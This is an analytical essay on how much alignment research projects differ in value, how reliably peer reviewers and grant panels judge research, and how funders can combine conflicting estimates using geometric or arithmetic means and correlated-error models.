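Daniel and Todd's best guess was that moderately to extremely heavy tails are common even in predicted performance, at least for complex work whose results can range over many orders of magnitude. They called this debatable and said the investigation had left them slightly less confident than before. They also agreed that a funder who thinks there is some chance of a heavy tail should expect outliers to matter more than in a thin-tailed world, because the heavy-tailed possibility contributes so much to the average. But they thought this adjustment should be proportional to that chance, so a small chance doesn't justify acting as if a heavy tail were certain.

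### Do projects differ by a factor of five or by eleven orders of magnitude?

Hillebrandt, discussing Sempere's first experiment, brought up Tomasik's essay *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* (2014). Tomasik estimated that the expected value of an extra dollar differs by at most 10 to 100 times among many charities, and probably by less than five times among those within one field. He accepted that actual outcomes can differ a million-fold, as they would if charities bought lottery tickets.

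One of his arguments is that every project has side effects, which narrow the gap between projects. In his example, charity A is 1,000 times as good as charity B on its main measure. Adding three kinds of indirect effect brings A's total to 1,030 and B's to 7, so the ratio drops to about 147. The same can happen with research. If paper A does 1,000 units of direct good and paper B does one, but each also does ten units of good by training its author, the ratio drops from 1,000 to about 92.

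*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a blog post replying to the essay, objected that indirect effects may multiply the direct effect instead of adding to it. If a charity's total impact is its direct impact times an uncertain multiplier, a 1,000-fold difference in direct impact remains a 1,000-fold difference in expected total impact. The post derives this from the linearity of expectations, but the result requires the multiplier to be independent of the direct impact and to have the same average for both charities.

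Some indirect effects of research, such as training the author, add a roughly fixed amount of value even if the paper fails. Others, such as adoption by other researchers, multiply whatever the paper achieved. The fixed effects keep an ordinary project from being almost worthless, but they don't limit how valuable the best projects can be. Tomasik's own example still leaves a 147-fold difference, so indirect effects alone can't reduce differences within a field to fivefold.

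Much of the rest of Tomasik's case depends on replaceability. If a project is clearly outstanding, other donors will probably pay for it, so one more dollar achieves less there than the project's quality suggests. Somebody else may also have the same idea later. Tomasik applied this argument to AI safety, which he guessed had about $1 million a year in funding in 2014. If the field was going to attract far more money, early work would end up as a tiny part of the total. But he allowed that early work might matter most by causing that growth, in which case its value could be very high.

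The replaceability argument works well for projects that other funders can recognise as outstanding. It applies less to a project that looks ordinary or strange to everyone except the person considering it, which may have no other source of money.

Replying to Hillebrandt under Sempere's results, Leech got a difference of eleven orders of magnitude by comparing a whole book, *Superintelligence*, with a wiki stub. If the book took 10,000 hours to write and the stub took one, the difference per hour of work is seven orders of magnitude. The calculation also multiplies readers by new points, which assumes that every reader takes in every point and that the thousandth point is worth as much as the first. If the average reader absorbed a tenth of the book, the difference shrinks by another order of magnitude. Without the book, some of its ideas would still have reached the public a few years later.

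Six orders of magnitude would still be an enormous difference, so Leech's broader point holds for the extremes. But his example compares opposite ends of a deliberately wide list, whereas Tomasik excluded the extremes and considered roughly the better half of registered American charities. A funder with a shortlist of serious alignment proposals is closer to Tomasik's case.

Proposals can also differ greatly in outcome but only slightly in expected value. Suppose the outcomes of the proposals on a shortlist have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.3. Half of all pairs of proposals will then differ in outcome by more than a factor of nine, and one pair in twenty by more than a factor of 500. But half of the pairs will differ in expected value by less than a factor of two, and 95% by less than a factor of seven, which is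 close to Tomasik's estimate.

But poor foresight can't fully justify his factor of five. He used "expected value" to mean the estimate somebody would reach after many years of studying a charity and its effects, and that much study ought to raise the correlation well above 0.3. At a correlation of 0.8, with the same spread of outcomes, one pair in twenty would differ in expected value by a factor of more than 160. For the factor of five to hold among alignment projects after that much study, their real value would have to vary by much less than one order of magnitude, or other funders would have to fund the best ones quickly.

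## How well do expert judgements of research hold up where they can be checked?

Nobody knows the true value of an alignment paper, so nobody can say which of Sempere's participants came closest to it. Other fields have better records, which allow two tests of expert judgement, and experts can pass either one and fail the other. The first test is whether separate groups agree when they judge the same work, which measures reliability. The second compares old scores with the citations, patents or sales that followed, which is a rough test of validity.

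### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the leading conferences in machine learning and accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. As its programme chairs in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with committees that didn't know a second copy of any paper existed. They wanted to find out whether the conference's fivefold growth had made its decisions more random, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found no sign that it had.

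| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| The same, if decisions were random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| The same, if decisions were random | 75% | 77% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected half. The 2014 figure is uncertain because the sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted.

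Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers. If those count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. Of those who replied, 48% said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

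The committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Noisy scores make some of this disagreement unavoidable. If the committees' scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.59, the committees would share about half of the papers they accepted, as they did, but only about a quarter of their top 3%. The actual overlap at the top was 11%, although with so few papers the shortfall could be due to chance.

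When most submissions are rejected, reviewers will agree more often on rejections than on acceptances, even if bad work is no easier to recognise than good work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and a gap like this may be mostly due to that effect. When one NeurIPS committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other rejected it 85% of the time, and when one accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have given 77% and 23%, so in both cases the committees covered about a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

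### How reliable is a single reviewer?

Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. It splits each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. They concluded that half of the variance left after removing harshness was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

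That estimate looks too favourable. If the shared half were real, the average scores of two sets of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence considered 0.55 a good match for their model, but they compared it with the figure for single reviewers. A correlation of 0.55 between the averages implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer's score. The 2021 scores give a similar figure, even those from before the reviewers discussed the papers. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other in 2014, which would make their scores more alike than independent ones.

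Differences in reviewers' general harshness accounted for only about 9% of the variance in the 2014 NeurIPS scores. Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular papers, so rescaling evaluators' answers, as a commenter proposed for Sempere's first experiment, may do little to reconcile them.

Unfamiliarity with the work can't be the whole explanation either, because even co-authors disagree about the merits of their own papers. The 2021 chairs also asked authors to rank their submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors who ranked the same joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, compared with the half expected from random guessing. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one higher in about a third of cases.

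### Grant applications

Grant reviewers judge research before it is done. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) examined the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to the same 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality in either. The reviewers also differed in how they converted a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two who listed the same faults might still score an application differently.

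The NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, and reviewers can easily look unreliable when applications are that similar in quality. But agreement was also low in an experiment with a wider range, in which 412 scientists each judged three of 48 NIH proposals, half of them funded and half unfunded.

The largest recent dataset comes from Norway. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and fixed their analysis plan in advance. The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, close to the 0.3 for NeurIPS. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised reliability to 0.50–0.65.

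Reviewers can give an application similar scores and still be unreliable, as two of the Norwegian funders show. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed from an application's mean score by 0.54 points on average, and reviewers for the Kavli Trust by a full point. Yet reliability was lower for Dam, at 0.18 compared with 0.26. The standard deviation of Dam's scores was half as large as Kavli's, so even small disagreements were enough to change the order of the applications.

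The same distinction may explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the experts who assessed applications for these European Union research grants, usually three per proposal, agreed very closely. It suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers will agree closely without necessarily being able to tell which proposals are best.

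Hesselberg and colleagues found that experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. Specialists may notice different strengths and flaws, so this doesn't make them worse judges. But a funder who replaces generalists with specialists may not get more consistent answers. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, which again suggests that removing a few eccentric reviewers wouldn't reduce it much.

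### British articles scored twice

Every few years, British universities submit research to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and subject panels score each article from one to four stars. Universities often submit the same co-authored article more than once, sometimes to different panels. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, used these duplicates from the 2021 assessment to see how often the scores matched.

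When different panels scored the same article, they gave it the same number of stars 58.9% of the time. Thelwall and colleagues project that this would fall to about 53% for articles that universities submitted only once, if another suitable panel had also scored them. Two different articles from the same journal had the same score 48.7% of the time, so knowing another panel's score for an article seems only slightly more informative than knowing the score of another article in the same journal.

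REF panels may legitimately use different criteria, so the 53% doesn't measure reviewer error. An economics panel and a public health panel might give a paper on hospital funding different scores and both be right. Sempere's experiments had a similar problem, because evaluators had different ideas of value. Within a single panel, duplicates received the same score 98.9% of the time, but many panels probably checked for discrepancies or copied the score across. Thelwall and colleagues' best guess for agreement within a panel without such checks is 86.4%. It comes from 44 archaeology articles, and they call it weak.

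They gathered the data to test whether software could predict the panels' scores. They trained it on citations, authors' track records, journals, and words from titles and abstracts. In the most predictable subjects, such as clinical medicine, physics and economics, it predicted the score correctly for 65% to 72% of articles.

Part of the software's success came from clues to a journal's prestige. The word "we" appeared in over 72% of four-star articles but in under 44% of those with one or two stars, apparently because it is common in the abstracts of prestigious journals. The software used the text mainly to recognise such journal styles, and it couldn't judge how significant or innovative a finding was. A program may therefore match expert scores more often than a second expert does without assessing the value of the research. Thelwall and colleagues advised against using the software's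 predictions to help decide scores until further trials had been done.

### Did the NeurIPS scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly and still choose badly if both accepted papers according to the number of references. To see how well the real committees had chosen, they looked up the citations of the 2014 papers seven years later. They traced all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. They used the logarithm of the citation count, which stops a few highly cited papers from dominating the result.

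- Among accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- Among rejected papers, it was 0.22.
- Reviewers had also answered a yes-or-no question about whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers correlated with citations at 0.16.
- The best predictor for accepted papers, at 0.25, was how confident reviewers felt about their own reviews.

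Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This is better evidence for the claim than the agreement rates, but the committees had used the quality scores to choose the accepted papers. Those papers therefore had a narrow range of high scores, which weakens the correlation between their scores and any other measure. The missing rejected papers could also distort the comparison.

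Reviewers missed some outliers. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers' confidence may have predicted citations because it reflected how clearly a paper was written. Clear papers are easier to review and to build on. If that's right, a funder could learn something from evaluators' confidence, but relying on it might lead the funder to prefer clear proposals to important ones.

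A correlation of 0.22 helps only a little in choosing projects. In the lognormal example, the best 1% of projects hold 49% of the value. Choosing 1% of projects using judgements with a correlation of 0.22 would capture 3.4% of the value, and with a correlation of 0.05 only 1.4%.

Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for different committees to make different ones. Committees that consistently undervalue a type of paper will reject it every time, while inconsistent committees will accept some of those papers. Similarly, an unusual alignment project has a better chance with five funders who disagree than with five who share a blind spot.

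### Two readings of the same NIH grants

The NIH gives each grant application a percentile score, on which lower is better. An analysis of 137,215 grants that it funded between 1980 and 2008 seemed to support the reviewers' judgements. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, led to papers with 15% fewer citations. This held even among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions. The gap was larger for the most successful papers, since the worse-scored grants produced 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year.

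Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the scores explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant that turned out to be in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

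The analyses reached different conclusions mainly because they covered different ranges of grants. The earlier one included some that had scored worse than 40, and reviewers can tell a good application from a mediocre one more easily than they can rank good ones. Fang and colleagues point out that changing citation habits could also have created part of the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for grants increased, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But this can't explain the earlier analysis's result, because it compared grants that the same review group had scored in the same year.

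The two analyses also measure different things. In Fang and colleagues' own data, citations fall by about 9.6 for each additional percentile point, so a grant scored at 15 would have about 96 fewer citations on average than one scored at 5. That is a third of the 291-citation average for all the funded grants, and an agency that funds thousands of grants would benefit from a difference of that size. But the standard deviation is 574 citations, so the score is nearly useless for predicting how any one grant will do. Peer review can be useful across many grants even if it is often wrong about which of two strong applications will do better.

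Both analyses suggest that the very best scores are somewhat informative. Fang and colleagues found that grants scored at 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, and in the earlier analysis the relationship was steepest among the top-rated applications. This is consistent with the poor overlap at the top at NeurIPS, because two committees could choose mostly different papers and each selection could still be somewhat better than average.

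Neither analysis can show what good research the NIH turned down, because both cover only funded grants. Rejected applicants may never do the research they proposed.

### Inventions that went ahead despite bad ratings

A Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee avoids part of this problem. According to a commenter on Daniel and Todd's review, many inventors who receive a bad rating try to start a company anyway, so researchers can see what happened to inventions the evaluators rated poorly. The commenter reported that 55% of the top-rated inventions succeeded commercially and none of the lowest-rated ones did.

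This is much more impressive than anything in the NeurIPS or NIH data, but it compares the two ends of the scale. Another commenter concluded that the evaluators could pick out the top 2% of inventions but could hardly distinguish among the rest of the top 20%. A bad rating might also have reduced an inventor's chances, for example by discouraging investors. Since the figures record only success or failure, they don't show whether the evaluators could tell a modestly profitable invention from one that would earn 1,000 times as much, which is the kind of difference that matters when outcomes are heavy-tailed.

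### What carries over to alignment research

Sempere's first group had an agreement score of 0.70, far above the reliability of a single NeurIPS or Norwegian reviewer, but it was judging a much more varied list. On a shortlist of serious alignment proposals, evaluators would probably agree about as poorly as peer reviewers do. They could do worse if they spent only two or three minutes on each comparison, though with finished projects, whose results are partly known, they could do better than NIH reviewers, who judge plans.

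The peer-review data can't show how many orders of magnitude evaluators would disagree by, because review scores are capped. At NeurIPS, the highest score, 10, means that a paper belongs in the top 5% of accepted papers. If the value of papers is lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude, a paper that just makes the top 5% is worth 44 times the median paper, and one that just makes the top 0.1% is worth about 1,200 times the median. Both would get a 10. Two reviewers could therefore agree on a 10 and still differ by a factor of 28 over what the paper is worth. Conversely, a split decision may reflect a difference of only 20% or 30% in perceived value. The finding about selection still applies to funding, since a funder must also choose which projects to support, whatever scale its evaluators use.

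The validity results are harder to transfer because they rely on citations, which are not the same as value. NeurIPS reviewers based their quality scores partly on rigour, which a paper can have without becoming influential, so a low correlation with citations doesn't prove they judged badly. The problem is worse for alignment research, where a report that persuades one AI company to change how it tests its models may be worth more than a popular benchmark and have no citations. A citation study would treat high ratings of that report as mistakes.

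Predictions about experiments are quicker to check. For example, a researcher could ask experts and language models whether a new method for detecting lies will beat an old one, then find out with a few weeks of work. But good predictions of this kind would cover only the chance that a paper's method works, which is one of the factors multiplied together to get the paper's value.

### How to test forecasts about safety grants

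Sempere's second experiment can't show whether anyone can predict the value of a safety grant, because the participants valued the grants four years after Open Philanthropy had made them. In a proper test, each evaluator would estimate, before the results were known, how valuable a proposal was likely to be relative to a reference project, and the probability of a few concrete events, such as an AI company using the resulting tool within three years. Other people who hadn't seen those forecasts would later judge what the project had achieved.

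The test should include rejected proposals where possible. Some will be funded elsewhere, just as other conferences published some papers that NeurIPS rejected, and following them would show whether the funder had turned down any outliers. A funder that tracked only its own grants would have the same narrow range of scores as the NIH studies, and would probably underestimate how well its evaluators can tell good proposals from bad ones.

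If the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes were 0.3, a funder would also need about 85 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were 0.2, the funder would need about 190. With only nine grants, as in Sempere's experiment, a correlation would have to reach 0.67 to be statistically significant, three times as high as the one between quality scores and citations for the rejected NeurIPS papers.

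## Does combining the estimates recover a signal?

Until somebody runs such a test, a funder who holds six conflicting estimates of a project has to turn them into one number. Averaging can help, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. How much it helps depends mostly on how much the projects' true values differ and how many of their errors the evaluators share, neither of which the funder can see in the average.

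### What six evaluators add to one

On the logarithmic scale, let T be the standard deviation of the items' true values and E the standard deviation of one evaluator's errors, both in orders of magnitude. Averaging *k* evaluators with independent errors divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

T² / (T² + E²/*k*).

The table uses the two lists from the earlier discussion of Moss's agreement figure, a varied one (T = 2) and one of similar grants (T = 0.5), with E set to 1. These values are illustrative, but E is probably about right, since the length of the scales in the first experiment and Moss's agreement figure together imply errors of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The table also gives the chance that the estimates put two randomly chosen items in the right order, assuming bell curves on the log scale.

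| | Varied list (T = 2): reliability | Right order | Similar grants (T = 0.5): reliability | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.80 | 85% | 0.20 | 65% |
| Six evaluators, independent errors | 0.96 | 94% | 0.60 | 78% |
| Six evaluators, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.91 | 90% | 0.38 | 71% |
| Unlimited evaluators, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.93 | 91% | 0.45 | 74% |

A funder would need 16 independent evaluators on the similar grants to match the reliability of one evaluator on the varied list, so agreement on a varied list is weak evidence that evaluators can choose reliably between similar grants.

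Sempere estimated two to five hours per participant for his grants experiment, so 16 evaluators would need only 32 to 80 hours in total. It would be much harder to find 16 people who know the field well and whose errors are independent.

### Errors that everybody shares

If none of the six evaluators has heard that a fellowship's students would have found other funding, all six will overrate the fellowship, and so will their average. When each pair of evaluators has errors correlated at ρ, the variance of the average error is

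E² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.

With six evaluators and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the error variance of the average is 0.42, compared with 0.17 if the errors were uncorrelated. The reliability for similar grants falls from 0.60 to about 0.38. Adding more evaluators brings the variance down towards ρE², which is 0.3 here, but never below it.

With this loss, a panel of *k* evaluators does only as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. That is 2.4 for the six evaluators, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3, for a panel of any size. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) finds that the value of each further source can fall very quickly when errors are positively correlated.

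A funder can't tell from the estimates alone how strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated. In the example, two evaluators' estimates for similar grants would correlate at 0.44, although only 0.20 of the variance in each evaluator's estimates reflects real differences between the grants. A funder who treated all of this agreement as signal would calculate a reliability of 0.83 for the average of six evaluators, more than twice the true figure.

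Researchers can measure shared error only where they know the right answers. The closest parallel to valuing research is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which tested 15 models on 529 questions that required estimating a quantity by rough reasoning, and measured their errors in orders of magnitude. The errors of two different models on the same question correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers from different models would be about as informative as 1.65 independent ones.

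Asking one model many times helped even less. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers centred on the truth would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model narrowed the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. These were fairly small models, and people with different educations and jobs presumably share fewer errors than copies of one model. Still, the result suggests that asking a model the same question 30 times may not give a funder a reliable valuation.

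Panels of stronger models have the same problem, to a lesser degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors correlated at 0.39, making the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. In a different task, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Model family, prompt style and training seed didn't explain the shared errors.

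Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less. Nobody has a comparable figure for people who value alignment research. Sempere's participants came from one circle, so some correlation is very likely, but the 0.3 in the table is only a guess.

People also share a tendency to compress large numbers. In the data that *Crowd control* (2020) analyses, the logarithm of the typical guess is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value, so the typical guess for a quantity of one million would be about 250,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models compressed more strongly, and all of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. If evaluators do the same with research, their average estimates will be in the right order from lowest to highest, but too close together. A true gap of six orders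 of magnitude would shrink to 5.4 at the human rate, and to between 3.1 and 4.7 at the models' rates.

### More people, different people or one careful person

If evaluators' errors are correlated at 0.3, the reliability for similar grants can't exceed 0.45, however many evaluators there are. Six evaluators whose errors correlated at 0.1 would reach 0.50. A funder therefore gains more by choosing people who are likely to make different mistakes than by adding people from the same circle. For alignment grants, this could mean including an engineer at an AI company who would use the results, or an academic who is sceptical of the funder's priorities.

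Adding evaluators for variety can make the combined estimate less accurate if the new ones know less. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. In Kohli's study, too, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel. Both studies could identify the best model afterwards because the answers were known, but a funder has no such record of accuracy for people who value alignment research.

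A funder could instead pay one person to investigate each grant thoroughly, which is close to the central authority that Sempere considered after his first experiment. An investigator whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude would be as reliable as six quick evaluators with independent errors of one order, and more reliable than six whose errors correlated at 0.3. But the funder would have no second opinion to reveal her mistakes. Hiring two investigators to work separately would cost twice as much and would at least show where they disagreed.

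### Geometric or arithmetic mean?

Six evaluators value a new tool for inspecting language models relative to a reference paper. Their answers are 0.1, 1, 1, 10, 10 and 1,000. The geometric mean is about 4.6, and the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 170. The last answer accounts for 98% of the arithmetic mean. Without it, the arithmetic mean would be 4.4 and the geometric mean would be 1.6.

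The geometric mean is the better choice if the differences are noise, meaning that everyone is estimating the same true ratio and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Experiments on the wisdom of crowds support this for guesses about factual quantities. According to *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2020), such guesses roughly follow a lognormal distribution, so the geometric mean represents the average opinion much better than the arithmetic mean.

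*Crowd control* recommends the median, because the logarithms of people's guesses have a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. The median of the six answers lies between 1 and 10, or at about 3 if the midpoint is taken on a log scale. Sempere called medians a terrible way to combine estimates of the grants, but didn't explain why. One drawback is that medians can ignore outliers even when most of the value is concentrated in them. If five evaluators think a project is worthless and one thinks it is worth 1,000, the median is zero however good the sixth evaluator's reasons are.

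The arithmetic mean is right in a different situation, where each evaluator has a coherent picture of the world and the funder doesn't know whose is correct. Perhaps the sixth evaluator thinks the law will require AI companies to inspect their models within two years, and the others think it never will. If the funder considers all six pictures equally likely, the expected value of the tool is 170, because a one-in-six chance of 1,000 contributes 167 of that.

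*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case for forecasts. One expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and the person asking doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the second expert instead says one in a million, the arithmetic mean only falls to 5%, but the geometric method gives 0.03%. Under the geometric method, one dismissive expert could therefore get a project rejected even though it might have a 5% chance of success.

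Even when the differences are noise, the geometric mean understates the expected value. It estimates the median, and a lognormal distribution's mean is higher than its median. For these six answers, the spread implies an expected value of about 11, still far below 170, if the errors are independent and the funder knows nothing else about the tool. When a funder is equally uncertain about every project, converting medians to means multiplies all the values by the same factor and doesn't affect their ranking.

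Real disagreements about alignment research contain some of each. Erratic answers are noise, but different views of how AI will go are not. A funder could first combine the estimates of people who share a picture, using the geometric mean, and then take an arithmetic average across the pictures, weighted by how likely each seems. If the five lower answers are noisy versions of one picture, their combined value is 1.6. Giving the sixth evaluator's picture a 5% chance then makes the tool worth

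0.95 × 1.6 + 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 52.

Nearly all of this comes from the 5%, so the funder should spend the available time on that number, starting with the sixth evaluator's reasons, which may be checkable facts. In the earlier example of a report that might persuade a funder to move money, an informed evaluator valued the report at 101 and an uninformed one at 1. If one of six evaluators were informed, the geometric mean would be 2.2 and the arithmetic mean 18, both far too low. Asking the informed evaluator one question would help more than any averaging rule.

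### Ratios can't be averaged without a common unit

If one evaluator says that paper A is worth ten times paper B, and another says that B is worth ten times A, the arithmetic mean of their ratios makes whichever paper is in the numerator seem about five times as valuable as the other. The ratios are 10 and 0.1 in either direction, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05. Their geometric mean is 1, so the papers seem equally valuable.

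The contradiction comes from an assumption about absolute values that neither evaluator made. The first might value A at 10 weeks of research time and B at 1 week. The second's ratio is compatible with many pairs of values, including these two:

- If the second evaluator values A at 0.1 weeks and B at 1 week, the averages are 5.05 for A and 1 for B, and A is five times as valuable.
- If the second evaluator values A at 10 weeks and B at 100, the averages are 10 for A and 50.5 for B, and B is five times as valuable.

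Averaging the ratios of A to B gives the first answer because it assumes that the evaluators agree about B, while averaging the ratios of B to A assumes that they agree about A. If the evaluators gave only ratios, the funder can't know which assumption, if either, is correct.

The same difficulty arises when people compare the welfare of humans and animals. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* warns that expected values can differ radically depending on which unit is held fixed across the possibilities. It argues for fixing the value of human welfare, because people know that value from their own experience. A similar unit for research might be a week of an experienced researcher's time, since most evaluators have some sense of what that is worth. The Goodhart paper used as the reference in Sempere's first experiment is less suitable. Taking the arithmetic mean of the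 six scales would have required assuming that all six evaluators gave that paper the same absolute value, but nobody had asked them whether they did.

The arithmetic mean is therefore correct only for expected values on a common scale. Evaluators whose actual views may differ have to state what they think the reference item is worth, as well as how the other items compare with it.

### When some values are negative

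Negative estimates invalidated Sempere's geometric means, and they caused the most trouble when an evaluator's estimates for the same grant differed in sign.

Dropping the negative answers would bias the result upwards, because it excludes the evaluators who think the project is harmful. Adding a constant to make every answer positive doesn't work either, because the sign of the result can depend on which constant is chosen. If two evaluators value a benchmark at −5 and 20, adding 6 to both, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 6 gives −0.9. Using 10 instead of 6 gives 2.2.

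In a comment on his first experiment, Sempere described another solution, a mixture of the evaluators' distributions. A computer picks an evaluator at random, draws a value from that evaluator's distribution, and repeats this thousands of times. The method can handle negative values, and it preserves the disagreement instead of reducing it to one figure. But the mean of a mixture is the arithmetic mean of the evaluators' means, so the evaluators need a common scale again, and one very high estimate can dominate the result. Using a mixture instead of a geometric mean also means assuming that any one evaluator may be right, rather than that the differences between evaluators are noise.

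If evaluators estimate benefits and harms separately, both quantities are positive, so the funder can take the geometric mean of each. In the earlier benchmark example, with 10 units of good and harms of 1, 9 and 11, the geometric mean of the harms is 4.6, which leaves a net value of 5.4. The arithmetic mean is 7, which leaves 3. The two methods still give different answers, but both are usable, and the funder can see that the evaluators disagree only about harm.

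### Putting different scales on the same footing

Several methods try to stop the evaluators with the longest scales from dominating. Sempere converts each estimate to a share of that evaluator's total, which gives every evaluator the same number of points. This also puts the estimates in a common unit, assuming all the evaluators would put the same absolute value on the whole list.

Averaging shares reduces the influence of evaluators whose values span a wide range, except on the item they value most. If one evaluator values three papers at 1, 10 and 100, the shares are about 0.9%, 9% and 90%. If another values them at 1, 100 and 10,000, the shares are about 0.01%, 1% and 99%. On average, the middle paper then has 11 times the share of the lowest one. The evaluators' own ratios for these two papers were 10 and 100, with a geometric mean of 32, so the second evaluator's opinion has almost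 no effect on the averaged ratio.

Shares also become extreme when harms nearly cancel benefits. An evaluator who values three grants at 10, 5 and −14 has a total of 1, so the shares are 1,000%, 500% and −1,400%, which would overwhelm the other evaluators' shares when combined.

Vasco Grilo, the commenter who suggested z-scores, applied them to the values, not their logarithms. On a list of 15 documents in which one is worth far more than all the others together, that document scores about 3.6 and each of the other 14 scores about −0.26, so the scores show the evaluator's favourite but lose the rest of the ranking. Taking logarithms first avoids this, but it brings back the problem with negative values and gives every evaluator's scale the same spread. Someone must then choose that spread before a funder can read a score as "ten times as valuable".

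Moss's regression, least squares on the log scale, doesn't rescale anyone's opinions. Ryan Carey had proposed it in the comments on the first experiment, but the method is much older. Kaiser and Serlin developed a least-squares solution for paired comparisons that works even with a lot of missing data and includes a measure of internal consistency. In one example, they rate university football teams, which don't all play each other.

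The method appeals to funders mainly because it tolerates missing data, so evaluators can skip grants they know nothing about. But squaring the errors gives outliers a lot of influence. If an evaluator's three routes from A to B imply ratios of 10, 10 and 10,000, least squares gives 100, which matches none of them. Moss recommended robust regression, which gives outliers less weight and would stay near 10. He also described a version for evaluators who give ranges, in which narrower ranges get more weight. That would be risky with the 2022 participants, because their ranges for the grants were much too narrow and the most overconfident answers would have the most influence.

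All of these methods tidy up the estimates without adding information about the research. An error that everybody shares remains after any of them.

### Relative value functions

Ozzie Gooen, who took part in both experiments, proposed storing estimates as a relative value function instead. This is a small program that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. It is useful when an evaluator can compare similar items quite precisely but is very unsure how one kind of item compares with another.

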